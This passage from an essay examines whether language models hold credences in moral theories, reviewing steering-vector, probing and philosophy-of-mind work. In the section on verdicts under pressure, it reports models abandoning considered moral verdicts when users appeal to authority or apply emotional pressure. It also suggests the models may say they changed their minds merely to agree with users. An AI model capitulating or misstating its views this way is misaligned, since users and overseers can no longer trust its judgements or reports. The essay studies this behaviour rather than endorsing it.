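If the vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of q, d accounts for (1 − q)/2 of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun found cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, so only about 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length distinguishes the two frameworks.

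The shared part seems to encode a request to apply some framework. It points in nearly the same direction as the change produced by an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework, and is less similar to the change produced by a paragraph of non-moral filler. The request may not be specific to ethics, since the shared part has a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by an instruction to take an economic perspective and one to take a legal perspective.

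For comparison, the cosines between the vectors for optimism and pessimism were only 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice its natural size each vector moved answers towards its own tone. So vectors of this kind can work when the targets have less in common. The framework vectors did worse at the same multiple. OLMo's pair passed the margin, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian vector lowering it more, and the quality of the answers fell too far for Xu and Sun to count the result as useful.

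The shared part also has a slight Kantian bias. Adding it alone moved answers towards the Kantian framework in all three models, but so did adding random vectors of the same length, and the two effects differed clearly only in OLMo. A researcher who tested only a Kantian vector could therefore see the expected movement and attribute it to the vector's Kantian content, when the utilitarian vector would have produced much of the same movement.

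Using d alone works better. At its natural size, it achieved about a tenth of the effect of instructions, no more than a random vector did. Scaled up, it achieved between a quarter and four tenths before the answers deteriorated too much. The models therefore carry some information that distinguishes the frameworks and that steering can use. Even replacing the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer with the one it has under an instruction did not reproduce that instruction's full effect. Xu and Sun infer that the instruction's own tokens continue to influence the answer.

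These results apply to three fairly small models and to vectors added mostly at one layer. Xu and Sun tested their main configuration on 32 new situations but most of the others on only eight. Scores from a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, supported the same conclusions, although the two sets of scores agreed only weakly on how Kantian individual answers were. The scores measure the reasoning a model expresses, not the verdict it reaches when the frameworks conflict.

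Xu and Sun built these vectors from instructions, and someone can apply a moral theory on request without believing it. The vectors' failure is therefore not evidence that the models have no credences in moral theories. Nor do the high scores for instructions show that a sentence in the prompt changed a model's credence by 0.80 or more.

The result is a more direct problem for probes. The logistic recipe produced almost the same direction as the average difference, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. A probe trained to distinguish utilitarian instructions from neutral ones would therefore respond strongly to Kantian instructions too. If the two instructions move the hidden state equally far, the Kantian one would raise the projection by roughly 85 to 90 per cent as much as the utilitarian one. A high output from such a "utilitarianism probe" might mainly mean that the model is applying some ethical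 framework.

### Moving the verdict

Other researchers have steered verdicts directly. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models whether acts were acceptable. Some questions cited a rule, such as being careful around animals you don't know, and others asked about the effects on those involved. Shi balanced the two framings so that "acceptable" was the correct answer equally often under each. This made it possible to train separate probes for the framing and the verdict.

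The two directions were almost independent. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, projections onto the style direction correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with the framing and close to zero with the verdict. The verdict direction had the opposite pattern. So these models do not represent rule-based questions and disapproval on a single scale of strictness.

Steering along the style direction also had large effects. In Qwen, adding the vector to questions that cited a rule raised the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by 2.0 when the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.9 when it was "unacceptable". A shift of 2.0 multiplies the odds by more than seven. Cohen's d, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was 1.03 and 1.66 respectively. At a lower steering strength, the vector had about 2.3 times the effect of random vectors.

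But a large effect may still differ from the one a credence would have. Shi reports that adding the style vector made "acceptable" more likely in all four combinations of framing and correct answer. A higher credence in utilitarianism should lower approval of an act that follows a rule but seriously reduces welfare, and a higher credence in a strict rule-based theory should lower approval of an act that breaks a rule. A rise in all four combinations looks more like a general willingness to approve. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The same paper's comparison of layers shows a fall of about 1.1 for rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", at the same layer and dose that elsewhere produced the rise of 2.0.

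Shi's best evidence against a general approval effect comes from ten pairs of questions in which the rule and consequence framings called for opposite answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10 and changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed ones. However, the log-odds for the consequence-framed questions moved towards "acceptable" by an average of 2.6. Shi acknowledges that the model may have been too confident in those answers for steering to reverse them. With only three changed answers, it is hard to rule out a general push towards approval.

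Shi avoids claiming that the style direction represents a moral theory, and warns in a footnote that a model whose activations separate the two conditions has distinguished two ways of being asked. Two results support this caution. On questions with new wording, a simple keyword search identified the framing more accurately than the probe, at 75 per cent against 59 per cent. On neutral prompts, the projection had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the style of reasoning the model chose. If the direction encoded a standing commitment to rules or consequences, we would expect some correlation.

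### Setting the share to 0.70

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) describes a method that looks more like a way to set credences directly. The user chooses weights for utilitarianism and deontology that add up to 1. The method then edits the hidden states so that their projections onto two directions match those weights after a softmax.

To find the directions, Yuan and colleagues looked for layers where the two frameworks depend on some of the same attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens) but on different units in the network that follows. They weakened the connection to one framework's units, had the model answer a large set of dilemmas, and then did the same for the other. For each of these layers they chose a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d along which the two sets of hidden states differed most in how much they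 varied. If a_U and a_D are the chosen weights, the method makes the smallest edit to the hidden state h that satisfies

(d − u)·h = ln(a_D / a_U).

For weights of 0.70 and 0.30, the right-hand side is ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85. After the edit, the projection onto the utilitarian direction is therefore 0.85 higher than the projection onto the deontological one.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason beginning with "From a" and the name of one of the two frameworks. The score was the probability of the utilitarian name at that point, divided by the combined probability of both names. In Llama-2-7B, settings of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 gave average scores of 0.72, 0.51 and 0.29. Writing the weights into the prompt instead gave 0.91, 0.37 and 0.03. The method was less accurate in the other two models, Vicuna-7B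 and Yi-1.5-6B, but the score still generally rose with the setting.

This is impressive control over which framework the model names. However, Yuan and colleagues did not report how the verdicts changed, so it is unclear whether the model's choices changed accordingly. They did ask people whether each reason matched the framework it named, and people said yes for 81 per cent of Llama's reasons and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. But many reasons would fit either framework. For example, after naming either deontology or utilitarianism, the model could plausibly say that lying to a friend would damage her trust. Swapping the names and asking people again would have shown how much the reasons themselves had changed.

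In an extra test that came closer to a question about moral theories, Yuan and colleagues asked Llama which principle should generally take priority: never violating individual rights or duties, or maximising welfare even if that sometimes means violating a right. The model chose welfare 73 per cent of the time with the dial at 0.70 and 23 per cent of the time with it at 0.30.

The match between the activation and the share of "welfare" answers does not show that the model has a credence of 0.70, because an agent with that credence need not answer "welfare" 70 per cent of the time. If it followed the theory it found more credible, it would answer "welfare" every time. Changing the activation could instead set how likely the model is to give each answer, which is useful to control but is not the model's confidence in either principle.

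### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between Xu and Sun's near-zero specificity and the other two studies' results comes from differences in what each study steered and measured. Xu and Sun's main vectors contrasted a framework with a neutral instruction, so most of each vector represented the request that the framework instructions shared. Shi contrasted rules with consequences, and Yuan and colleagues chose directions that differed between the frameworks, which should remove much of that shared component. Xu and Sun also obtained a moderate effect when they isolated the component that separates the frameworks and used a large dose.

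The measurements matter just as much. A model could score 0.72 on Yuan and colleagues' test by naming utilitarianism more often, without raising its score on Xu and Sun's test, where naming a theory earns no credit. Yuan and colleagues' score is also a share, so it cannot show that an answer has become both more Kantian and more utilitarian. Shi's measure records approval but not reasons. In principle, the same vector could raise approval and make a model name utilitarianism while leaving the content of its reasoning almost unchanged.

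Some disagreement may remain. Yuan and colleagues edited several layers in older models, while Xu and Sun found that adding vectors at three layers had an effect like that of a larger dose at one layer. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model with the same directions. The simplest way to settle this would be to apply Yuan and colleagues' edits, remove the requirement to name a framework, and score the free answers for both.

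The ETHICS probe directions showed a cruder version of the same problem, since they changed preferences between options A and B but not ethical accuracy. Xu and Sun also describe a later study by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan of eleven models and six moral systems. In that study, directions that contrasted different pairs of frameworks could substitute for one another, and their effects passed through a small shared subspace related to endorsement. This fits the approval effect in Shi's results and gives another reason to test any framework vector on acts that all the theories condemn.

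### Information that a model carries but does not use

Steering along a direction that a probe can detect may have no effect. Huang and colleagues distinguish the layers where their probe could detect moral frameworks from those where steering could change them. The probe did best at layer 63 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 in Qwen2.5-72B, out of 81 layers in each by their count. In both models, the framework with the most points changed between consecutive steps of reasoning more than half the time. They estimate from the probe's outputs that steering could reduce this switching by at most 6.7 to 8.9 per cent.

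They also steered each model as it generated text. Steering strengthened the link between keeping to one framework and answering accurately in Qwen but erased it in Llama. Similar probes can therefore read similar labels from two models even when the underlying states have different effects.

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, has a clearer example of information that can be decoded from a model but doesn't influence its choices. It compares the base version of Gemma-3-4B, trained only to continue text, with a version trained further to follow instructions. Both models were asked whether the actions were justified in 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each with a sympathetic and a condemning account of the same events.

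| | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic versus condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the "Yes" minus "No" logit from a sympathetic account | +0.04 | +12.18 |

A probe could tell the two kinds of account apart almost as well in the base model as in the instruction-trained model, but the difference had a very large effect on the instruction-trained model's answer and no detectable effect on the base model's. The framing direction was also much more closely aligned with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No" after instruction training, with a cosine of 0.31 at layer 25, up from 0.04 in the base model.

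The influence in the trained model was causal. When the researchers copied the layer 20 hidden state at the final token from the model's run on one account into its run on the other, the answer moved 52 to 89 per cent of the way towards the first account's answer, depending on the direction of the swap. Disabling ten particular attention heads removed 59 per cent of the original difference, while disabling ten random ones had almost no effect.

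The base model's null result is harder to interpret. The model has only learned to continue text, so it may not express approval by answering "Yes". It might well use the difference between a sympathetic and a condemning account to predict what the narrator says next. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that this information did not affect the model's answer to this question. The information also concerns an author's sympathies, not the truth of a moral theory. Still, the two probe accuracies alone would not have shown which model's judgements depended on the information the probe detected.

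### What a positive or a null result would show

None of the studies by Xu and Sun, Shi, or Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of welfare at stake against the seriousness of a duty, so none measured the ratio at which a model's choice switches. Suppose researchers measured it, then steered a model to raise the reading for "Act utilitarianism is true" on a probe trained to detect truth on settled facts. Suppose also that this steering cut the ratio by the predicted factor, left choices unchanged where the moral theories agree, lowered the model's stated confidence in Kant's and Ross's theories, and raised its forecast that careful study would support act utilitarianism. A moral weight or a general tendency to approve could not easily produce all of these effects, so on a functional-role account they would be strong evidence that the state can play the role of a credence in choice.

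Even if steering a state changes the model's choices, that would not show that the state normally affects them, because the model might be responding to a value the state would seldom reach on its own. The researchers could check by giving the model a good argument for utilitarianism and recording how far the ratio falls, then repeating the run while holding the probed state at its value from before the argument. If the ratio stayed at its old level, the argument must have worked largely through that state. If the ratio fell just as far as before, the argument must have affected the model's choices by another route, and the probed state just happened to change at the same time.

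A positive result would also leave the credence's level unknown, since the ratio reveals only the change in odds.

Null results are easier to get and have more possible explanations. The added vector may be too small, or it may consist mostly of something that rival theories share. The model may store the same information in several places, so that changing one of them makes little difference. Shi found signs of this, since adding the style and verdict directions changed the model's judgements but removing them had almost no selective effect. The relevant state may also be at tokens other than the ones changed, as Xu and Sun concluded about their instructions.

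The controls determine what a null result can rule out. Xu and Sun's null result is informative because instructions changed their scores, the method worked with tone vectors, and the confidence interval excluded a useful effect. A test for credence would need a different positive control, such as a persuasive argument, because an instruction to apply utilitarianism changes the task and not the evidence. If an argument cut the ratio by 3.5, but steering that raised the probe's reading as much as the argument did left the ratio within a few per cent of its starting value, the reading alone would not be the credence that guides the model's choices. The model might still hold such a credence in a different state or across many states.

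## Whether distributed and context-dependent states can be credences

A language model's credence in act utilitarianism might be a pattern spread across thousands of numbers, and the pattern might change from one prompt to the next. Some philosophers have argued that a state spread out in this way cannot be a belief, and their argument would apply equally to credences. Changes between prompts raise a separate worry, because someone who is 70 per cent confident of a theory in the morning should be about as confident in the afternoon if nothing relevant has happened in between.

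### The argument from distributed networks

The best-known argument against distributed beliefs comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. (This is William Ramsey, not the Frank Ramsey who inferred credences from preferences.) In everyday life, we treat beliefs as separate states that we can lose or be influenced by one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train, either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that he is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, or whether both did.

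Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to classify simple sentences as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to give an output above 0.9 for true sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and below 0.1 for false ones such as "Cats have gills". It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true, although that was not one of its 16 training sentences. But no part of the network stored any particular sentence, because every weight contributed to many answers. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the differences between the two networks were scattered throughout, and none corresponded to the extra sentence.

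Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A distributed network has no separate part that represents any particular claim.
2. So the representation of a particular claim cannot play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Beliefs do play such roles, since it makes sense to say that one belief and not another led someone to a conclusion.
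4. So if the best account of a mind is a network of this kind, our ordinary account of belief is false of it.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that in that case there would be no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. They do not claim that human minds are networks of this kind. Language models fit the description more clearly than people do, so the argument more directly challenges the claim that they have credences. If the argument works, it makes no sense to ask whether a model advised someone to break a promise because of its credence in utilitarianism or because of something else it believes.

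### Replies to the argument

Egan's main objection is that the second step does not follow from the first. It would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part of the network to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for that. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if its molecules do not form a unit that matters in biochemistry.

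Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offer a counterexample to the idea that if the units encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in those units must be active too. Egan describes their example as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can appear or disappear without the others. A defender of the original argument could reply that whatever acts separately in such a network is not truly distributed, so it is unclear how much a small example can settle.

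The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a different reply, that networks like the one for dogs and cats are too weak for us to learn much about minds from them. Information passes through them once, from input to output, so they lack even short-term memory. A language model also passes information forwards through its layers, but it takes its own earlier words as input each time it produces a new one, which gives it a kind of working memory that the small network lacks.

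Ramsey and colleagues also objected that the many possible networks that accept "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a science of networks could describe. Smolensky, in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, defends belief against this objection. A simple case suggests that the objection may be too quick. A network with no hidden units works like a linear probe, accepting a sentence x when w·x + b is greater than 0. Two such networks can differ in every weight, but all those that accept x lie on the same side of one boundary in the space of possible weights. This shared property is easy to state, although nobody would find it by inspecting single weights.

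Andy Clark proposed a test for which belief caused an act, even when a network stores its beliefs mixed together. On his view, a belief caused an act if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails when another belief would have had the same effect. Suppose a belief about a train led Clouseau to a conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion.

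Researchers have a better test for a language model, because they can record its hidden states and hold some of them fixed. Suppose a model advises breaking a promise to help a friend, either because of its credence in utilitarianism or because it believes the friend has other helpers. The researchers could lower the probed credence and rerun the model, holding the states that carry the belief about helpers at their original values so that a change in this belief could not affect the advice. If the advice still changed, the credence had influenced it. But this test is possible only if the researchers can change one state without changing the other.

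### Linear directions

Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden way in which distributed networks encode claims separately. Linear directions, which the authors did not consider, are a good candidate. Suppose a toy hidden state has only two entries, and two claims have the directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. If the projections are 0.85 and 0.30, the hidden state is

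h = 0.85 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ = (0.75, 0.50).

Both entries of the hidden state help represent both claims. If we remove the first projection, both entries change and the hidden state becomes (0.24, −0.18), but its projection onto d₂, which represents the second claim, is still 0.30. Researchers, or the model's own later layers, can therefore change one representation separately from another even when it is spread over every unit.

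This works perfectly only when the directions are at right angles. Haybron, in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks* (2000), argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular pieces of stored information comes from superposition, not distribution. Superposition means storing many pieces of information in the same place. If a model represents more claims than its hidden states have entries, some directions must overlap, so a change along one direction also changes the projections onto others.

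The directions for different moral theories may overlap heavily, as Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors did. Those vectors came from instructions, and a model's credences might have quite different directions. But if credence directions overlapped this much, raising the utilitarian reading would also raise the Kantian one, even though a higher credence in one theory should lower the total credence in its rivals.

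Ramsey and colleagues also argue that a pattern of activation cannot be a lasting belief, because it exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Most people, by contrast, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they seldom think about it. The argument applies to probes because the hidden state that a probe reads is gone once the model has finished processing the text. At best, that state is the active form of a credence, and the standing credence is the model's disposition, fixed by its weights, to enter that state when the subject comes up.

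They reply that such dispositions are inseparable in a distributed network, so none of them can act on its own. Egan thinks requiring them to do so is too demanding. The rival theory treats beliefs as sentence-like symbols in the head, but people have far more standing beliefs than symbols, so its defenders also have to treat many beliefs as dispositions. Nobody stores a separate symbol for the belief that 7,412 is even. If people can still believe it, the lack of a stored symbol should not prevent a model from having a standing credence in utilitarianism.

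Stich later doubted that arguments of this type could show that beliefs don't exist. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. For beliefs not to exist, as phlogiston doesn't, our ordinary views about them would have to be more wrong than that, and he suspects that there is no fact about how much more. If he is right, a state in a language model could have most but not all of the features of a credence, and there might be no further fact about whether it was one.

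### Twenty-six layers

A probe reads one layer at a time, and several layers may give equally good readings. The probes that Huang and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B had an average divergence of 0.1234 at layer 63, the best layer, and 0.1241 at layer 50. In that model, 26 of the 81 layers came within 0.005 of the best one, and in Qwen2.5-72B 14 layers did. Probes at another 23 Qwen layers failed badly, which Huang and colleagues attribute to unstable probe training. If these readings were credences, a researcher would have to say which of the 26 Llama readings was the model's credence.

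The probes may be reading one state in 26 places, rather than 26 different states that we have to choose between. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information written at layer 45 can still be present at layer 63.

However, probes can have equal average errors and still disagree about particular texts. Suppose utilitarianism and deontology were the only frameworks, and the scorer split a text's points evenly between them. A probe that gives utilitarianism 0.73 and one that gives it 0.27 would both diverge from this split by about 0.12, which matches the average error of the best Llama layer, but they would rank the two frameworks in opposite orders. Researchers should therefore check that probes at different layers agree on individual texts before treating any single reading as the model's.

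If the layers disagree, a probe's low error at one layer is a poor reason to prefer that layer, because the labels record only which considerations a text invokes. On a functional-role account, the relevant value is the one that later layers use to produce a choice. An earlier layer might hold a provisional value that the model later revises. To find the relevant value, researchers would change the state at one layer at a time and let the model finish its computation.

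Huang and colleagues' comparison of layers does not do this. They estimated that steering would reduce switching between frameworks most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where their probes did best. But they added the vector to stored hidden states and applied the probe at the same layer, without running the rest of the model. As they point out, these estimates do not show which layer is best to steer.

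### Decoding and representing

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein discuss what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier may succeed by using differences that the rest of the brain does not use.

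The same worry applies to a language model, where a component in a later layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix W. If d is the probe's direction and Wd = 0, changing the hidden state's projection onto d does not change that component's output. A probe could read the direction perfectly, at 26 layers or at all 81, even if the direction affected no later component. Finding the information in more layers therefore does not make it more likely that the model uses it to represent anything.

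Decodable states may still be representations even though the dictum fails, but researchers have to connect what they decode with what the system does. One way is to check whether the system responds more quickly or more consistently to texts with more extreme projections. Intervening on the decoded states provides stronger evidence, and is easier in a language model than in a brain.

### A credence with no stored number

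So far we have assumed that a credence of 0.70 would be a quantity somewhere in the model. Thomas Icard proposes an alternative in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016). On his view, a person can generate possibilities from an internal model of the world, and her subjective probability for an outcome is her propensity to generate it. If she would imagine rain in 70 per cent of her attempts to picture tomorrow, her credence in rain is 0.70, even though she has not stored that number anywhere.

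This account suits language models, which produce text by sampling. Suppose that a model reasons from scratch about which moral theory is correct and settles on utilitarianism in 70 runs out of 100. It might then have a credence of 0.70 in utilitarianism even if no direction in its hidden states encodes that number, so failing to find such a direction would not be evidence against the credence. A probe could still help predict how often the model settles on utilitarianism, as Teplica and colleagues' probe did for the frequency of correct answers.

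A sampling account can also explain some differences between decision rules. An agent that has a credence of 0.70 in utilitarianism, ignores the stakes and acts on a single sample will follow utilitarianism 70 per cent of the time. If it takes three samples and goes with the majority, the figure is 78 per cent, and with a very large number of samples it is close to 100. Agents with the same credences can therefore either match their choices to those credences or almost always follow their favourite theory, depending on how many samples they take.

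Applying this idea to language models raises two problems. The frequency depends on the temperature, as it did for the repeated answers that Keeling and Street discussed. A model may also generate a conclusion because it is imitating someone, and then the frequency might only match the share of utilitarians among the philosophers in its training text. To count as credence on Icard's account, the propensity would have to belong to the process the model uses to choose its actions.

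### Three reasons for a reading to change

Suppose a probe's output for "Act utilitarianism is true" is 0.70 after one prompt and 0.50 after another. If the output fell because the second prompt contained new evidence, such as the case of the surgeon and the five patients, that would support reading the output as a credence.

Alternatively, the second prompt may be about something unrelated to utilitarianism, such as how long it takes to move house. A low reading might then show only that the credence is inactive, just as a convinced Kantian still holds her view when she is thinking about something else.

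The second prompt may also just reword the first. A reasonable agent would then have no reason to change her mind, so a large change in the probe's reading counts against calling it a credence. The ETHICS probes have this problem, since their outputs changed when Xu and colleagues reworded the scenarios.

Researchers can measure how much of the variation is due to wording. They could write several arguments about utilitarianism, put each in several different ways, and take a reading after every version. The intraclass correlation is

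ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within),

where V_between is the variance between different arguments and V_within is the variance between wordings of the same argument. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.12 between arguments and 0.05 between wordings, the intraclass correlation is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0025), or about 0.85. If the two standard deviations were the other way round, it would be about 0.15, and the reading would depend mostly on how the writer happened to phrase things.

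Wording can be evidence, which complicates the comparison. A sneering version of an argument suggests that its author has not thought hard about the other side, and a version full of technical terms suggests an expert. The researchers should therefore vary the tone in the same ways for every argument, so that tone does not correlate with any one argument.

### Switching between moral frameworks

Huang and colleagues found that the dominant framework, meaning the one with the most points, often changed within a single answer. It changed between consecutive steps 57.7 per cent of the time for GPT-5, 56.7 per cent for Llama and 55.4 per cent for Qwen. Only 16 to 18 per cent of answers had the same dominant framework throughout. If the dominant framework were the theory in which the model had the highest credence, that theory would change at least twice in 65 per cent of Llama's answers.

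But the considerations that a text invokes can change without any change in credence. Someone deciding whether to break a promise may think first about her duty to her friend and then about the good she could do for a stranger. She is now thinking about a different part of the problem, but she may be as confident in each moral theory as before.

The model also had a different task at each of the four steps: identifying the moral issue, considering intentions and context, evaluating the situation from several perspectives, and reaching a judgement. In all three models, utilitarianism ranked highest at the third step, whichever framework had led before. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for several perspectives may invite a comparison of costs and benefits. To the extent that it does, the models were answering a different question at that step.

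The measure also exaggerates small changes. The leading framework often got only about 35 of the 100 points, so if deontology falls from 35 points to 33 and utilitarianism rises from 33 to 35, that counts as a complete switch. For comparison, a leader chosen at random from the five frameworks at each step would change 80 per cent of the time.

Using several frameworks also doesn't seem to be a sign of poor reasoning. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave 100 scenarios to six OpenAI models. When the models reasoned in steps and could draw on any framework, they agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8 per cent of the time. When they had to keep to one framework, the figure fell to 53.4 per cent, about the same as when they did not reason in steps. We might expect the same result from a careful judge who thinks more than one kind of consideration matters, or who is unsure which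 theory is right.

### Changing a verdict under pressure

In another test, Huang and colleagues tried to persuade Llama and Qwen to change their verdicts. They chose 20 answers that kept to one framework and 20 that switched between frameworks, and challenged each answer in three ways, for 60 attempts per group. The replies described at least a partial change of judgement in 88.3 per cent of attempts on the switching answers and 68.3 per cent on the consistent ones.

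| Challenge | Consistent answers that changed | Switching answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Redescribing the case in terms of consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Appealing to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 70% | 85% |

The challenge about consequences accounts for 8 of the 12 extra changes. The reported p-value of 0.015 also overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 120 attempts as independent even though each answer appears three times.

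Even a reliable difference could have several explanations. The switching answers may have come from dilemmas where the considerations were so closely balanced that a small change was enough to reverse the verdict. In the promise case, for example, an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness changes her advice when her credence in utilitarianism passes 0.83. A move from 0.82 to 0.84 would be enough, so we can infer little from a reversed verdict about how far a credence has moved. A redescription may also draw attention to consequences that the first answer left out, and it would be reasonable to respond to those.

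The high rates for appeals to authority are more troubling. An expert's opinion is some evidence about a moral question, but it hardly seems enough to justify changing a considered verdict 19 times out of 20. Perhaps the models' confidence was very fragile, as in Dies and colleagues' less stable beliefs. The models may also have learned to agree with users and so said that they had changed their minds, in which case their credences may not have changed at all. Researchers could check this by asking the model about a similar dilemma later in the conversation, without repeating the challenge. A real change in credence should affect the new verdict, which a merely polite concession might leave unchanged.

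### Fragmented belief

The best defence of context-dependent credences is that human beliefs also depend on context. David Lewis, for example, used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had separate fragments of belief that guided him in different situations, rather than a single contradictory picture of the town.

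Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo apply fragmentation theory to questions that people can answer in one form but not in another. Many English speakers cannot think of a word that ends in "mt", but they immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" does. On this theory, they have the information for some purposes but not for others. A full description of someone's beliefs would then be more like a table, with an entry for each situation or type of question, than a single list.

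A model could be fragmented in the same way. Its credence in utilitarianism might be 0.70 when it advises a health ministry about vaccines and 0.30 when it advises someone about a promise to a friend. If each number guided the model's advice in that setting, it would be reasonable to call both of them credences. But it would be a mistake to report the reading from one setting as the model's general credence.

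Fragmentation could even account for some sensitivity to wording, since the two questions about "dreamt" differ mainly in how they ask for the same information. But if every new phrasing gets its own fragment, the theory fits any pattern of readings. It becomes testable if there are only a few fragments and researchers can say in advance which prompts belong to which. Readings should then be stable and coherent within each fragment, and predict the model's choices there better than readings from other fragments do.

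People try to repair inconsistencies when they notice them, which suggests another test. Once Lewis put his beliefs about the street and the railway together, he saw that they could not all be true. Researchers could put the questions about vaccines and the friend in a single prompt, point out that both depend on whether utilitarianism is true, and take the two readings again. If the readings moved closer together, the model would seem to have held two fragments of opinion about one claim. If they stayed at 0.70 and 0.30, the probe might be tracking the subject of each question, or the model might be worse than people at connecting its fragments.

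### Whose credence it would be

Even if a probe's readings are stable, we still have to say whose credences they would be. They might belong to the trained model, meaning the weights that every user shares, to the model in one conversation, including the text so far, or to a persona, such as the helpful assistant that a model usually plays. Smolin and Wilder, who tested the first two possibilities against each other, note that philosophers have defended all three.

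Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state. If a user presents a strong objection to utilitarianism on Monday, it will have no effect on a new conversation on Tuesday. The trained model therefore does not respond to evidence as a credence should, unless its developers train it further. The model's state does respond this way within a single conversation, but the changes are lost when the conversation ends.

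Smolin and Wilder's experiment used the same three factual subjects as their main study and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject, a model reasoned about the unknown fact five separate times, without having to give a number. The researchers then added a request for a probability to each piece of reasoning and ran the model from there several times. Because the model samples its words at random, the five pieces of reasoning could differ even though they started from the same information.

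They used an intraclass correlation, this time dividing the variance between pieces of reasoning by the total variance for a case. It was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in the model's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. The rest was variation among answers that followed identical reasoning.

They also had each model respond to all 16 of their earlier prompts after every piece of reasoning. The belief inferred from some of the responses generally predicted the others better when both sets followed the same reasoning. However, responses that followed different reasoning about the same case usually still had some predictive value. Conversations with the same model therefore seem to start from similar beliefs and diverge as the model reasons, so both the model and the individual conversation could have credences.

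No one seems to have run this experiment on moral theories, and the results could differ. A model has to work out who the werewolf is from a transcript, so chance variation in its reasoning can strongly affect its answer. But its training text contains thousands of discussions of utilitarianism, so it may reach much the same view every time. If it did, we could naturally attribute the credence to the trained model. If half of the variation again depended on the reasoning, a single reading of 0.70 would describe only one conversation, and we would need to average readings from many conversations to make a claim about the trained model.

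The two levels should also fit together. A coherent agent who trusts her own reasoning cannot expect it to change her mind in a particular direction, because she would then have grounds to change her mind already. Her credence before reasoning should therefore equal the average of the credences she might end up with:

c_before = Σ_r Pr(r) × c_after(r),

where r is a possible course of reasoning. If five equally likely courses would leave a model at 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, it should start at 0.70. Researchers could take a probe's reading before the model reasons and compare it with the average reading afterwards. If the average were 0.85, either the model would be incoherent or the probe would be measuring different things at the two points.

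To test whether a credence belongs to a persona, researchers could ask a model to play Bentham for part of a conversation and then return to being the assistant. Suppose the probe's reading for utilitarianism started at 0.40, rose to 0.95 during the role-play and then returned to 0.40. An actor who plays Bentham does not become a utilitarian, so the 0.95 would be best understood as part of the performance. If the assistant's reading also stayed near 0.40 in other conversations, there would be good reason to attribute that credence to the assistant persona. But if the reading stayed at 0.95 after the role-play, even though the model had heard no argument for utilitarianism, it would be hard to treat either number as a credence.
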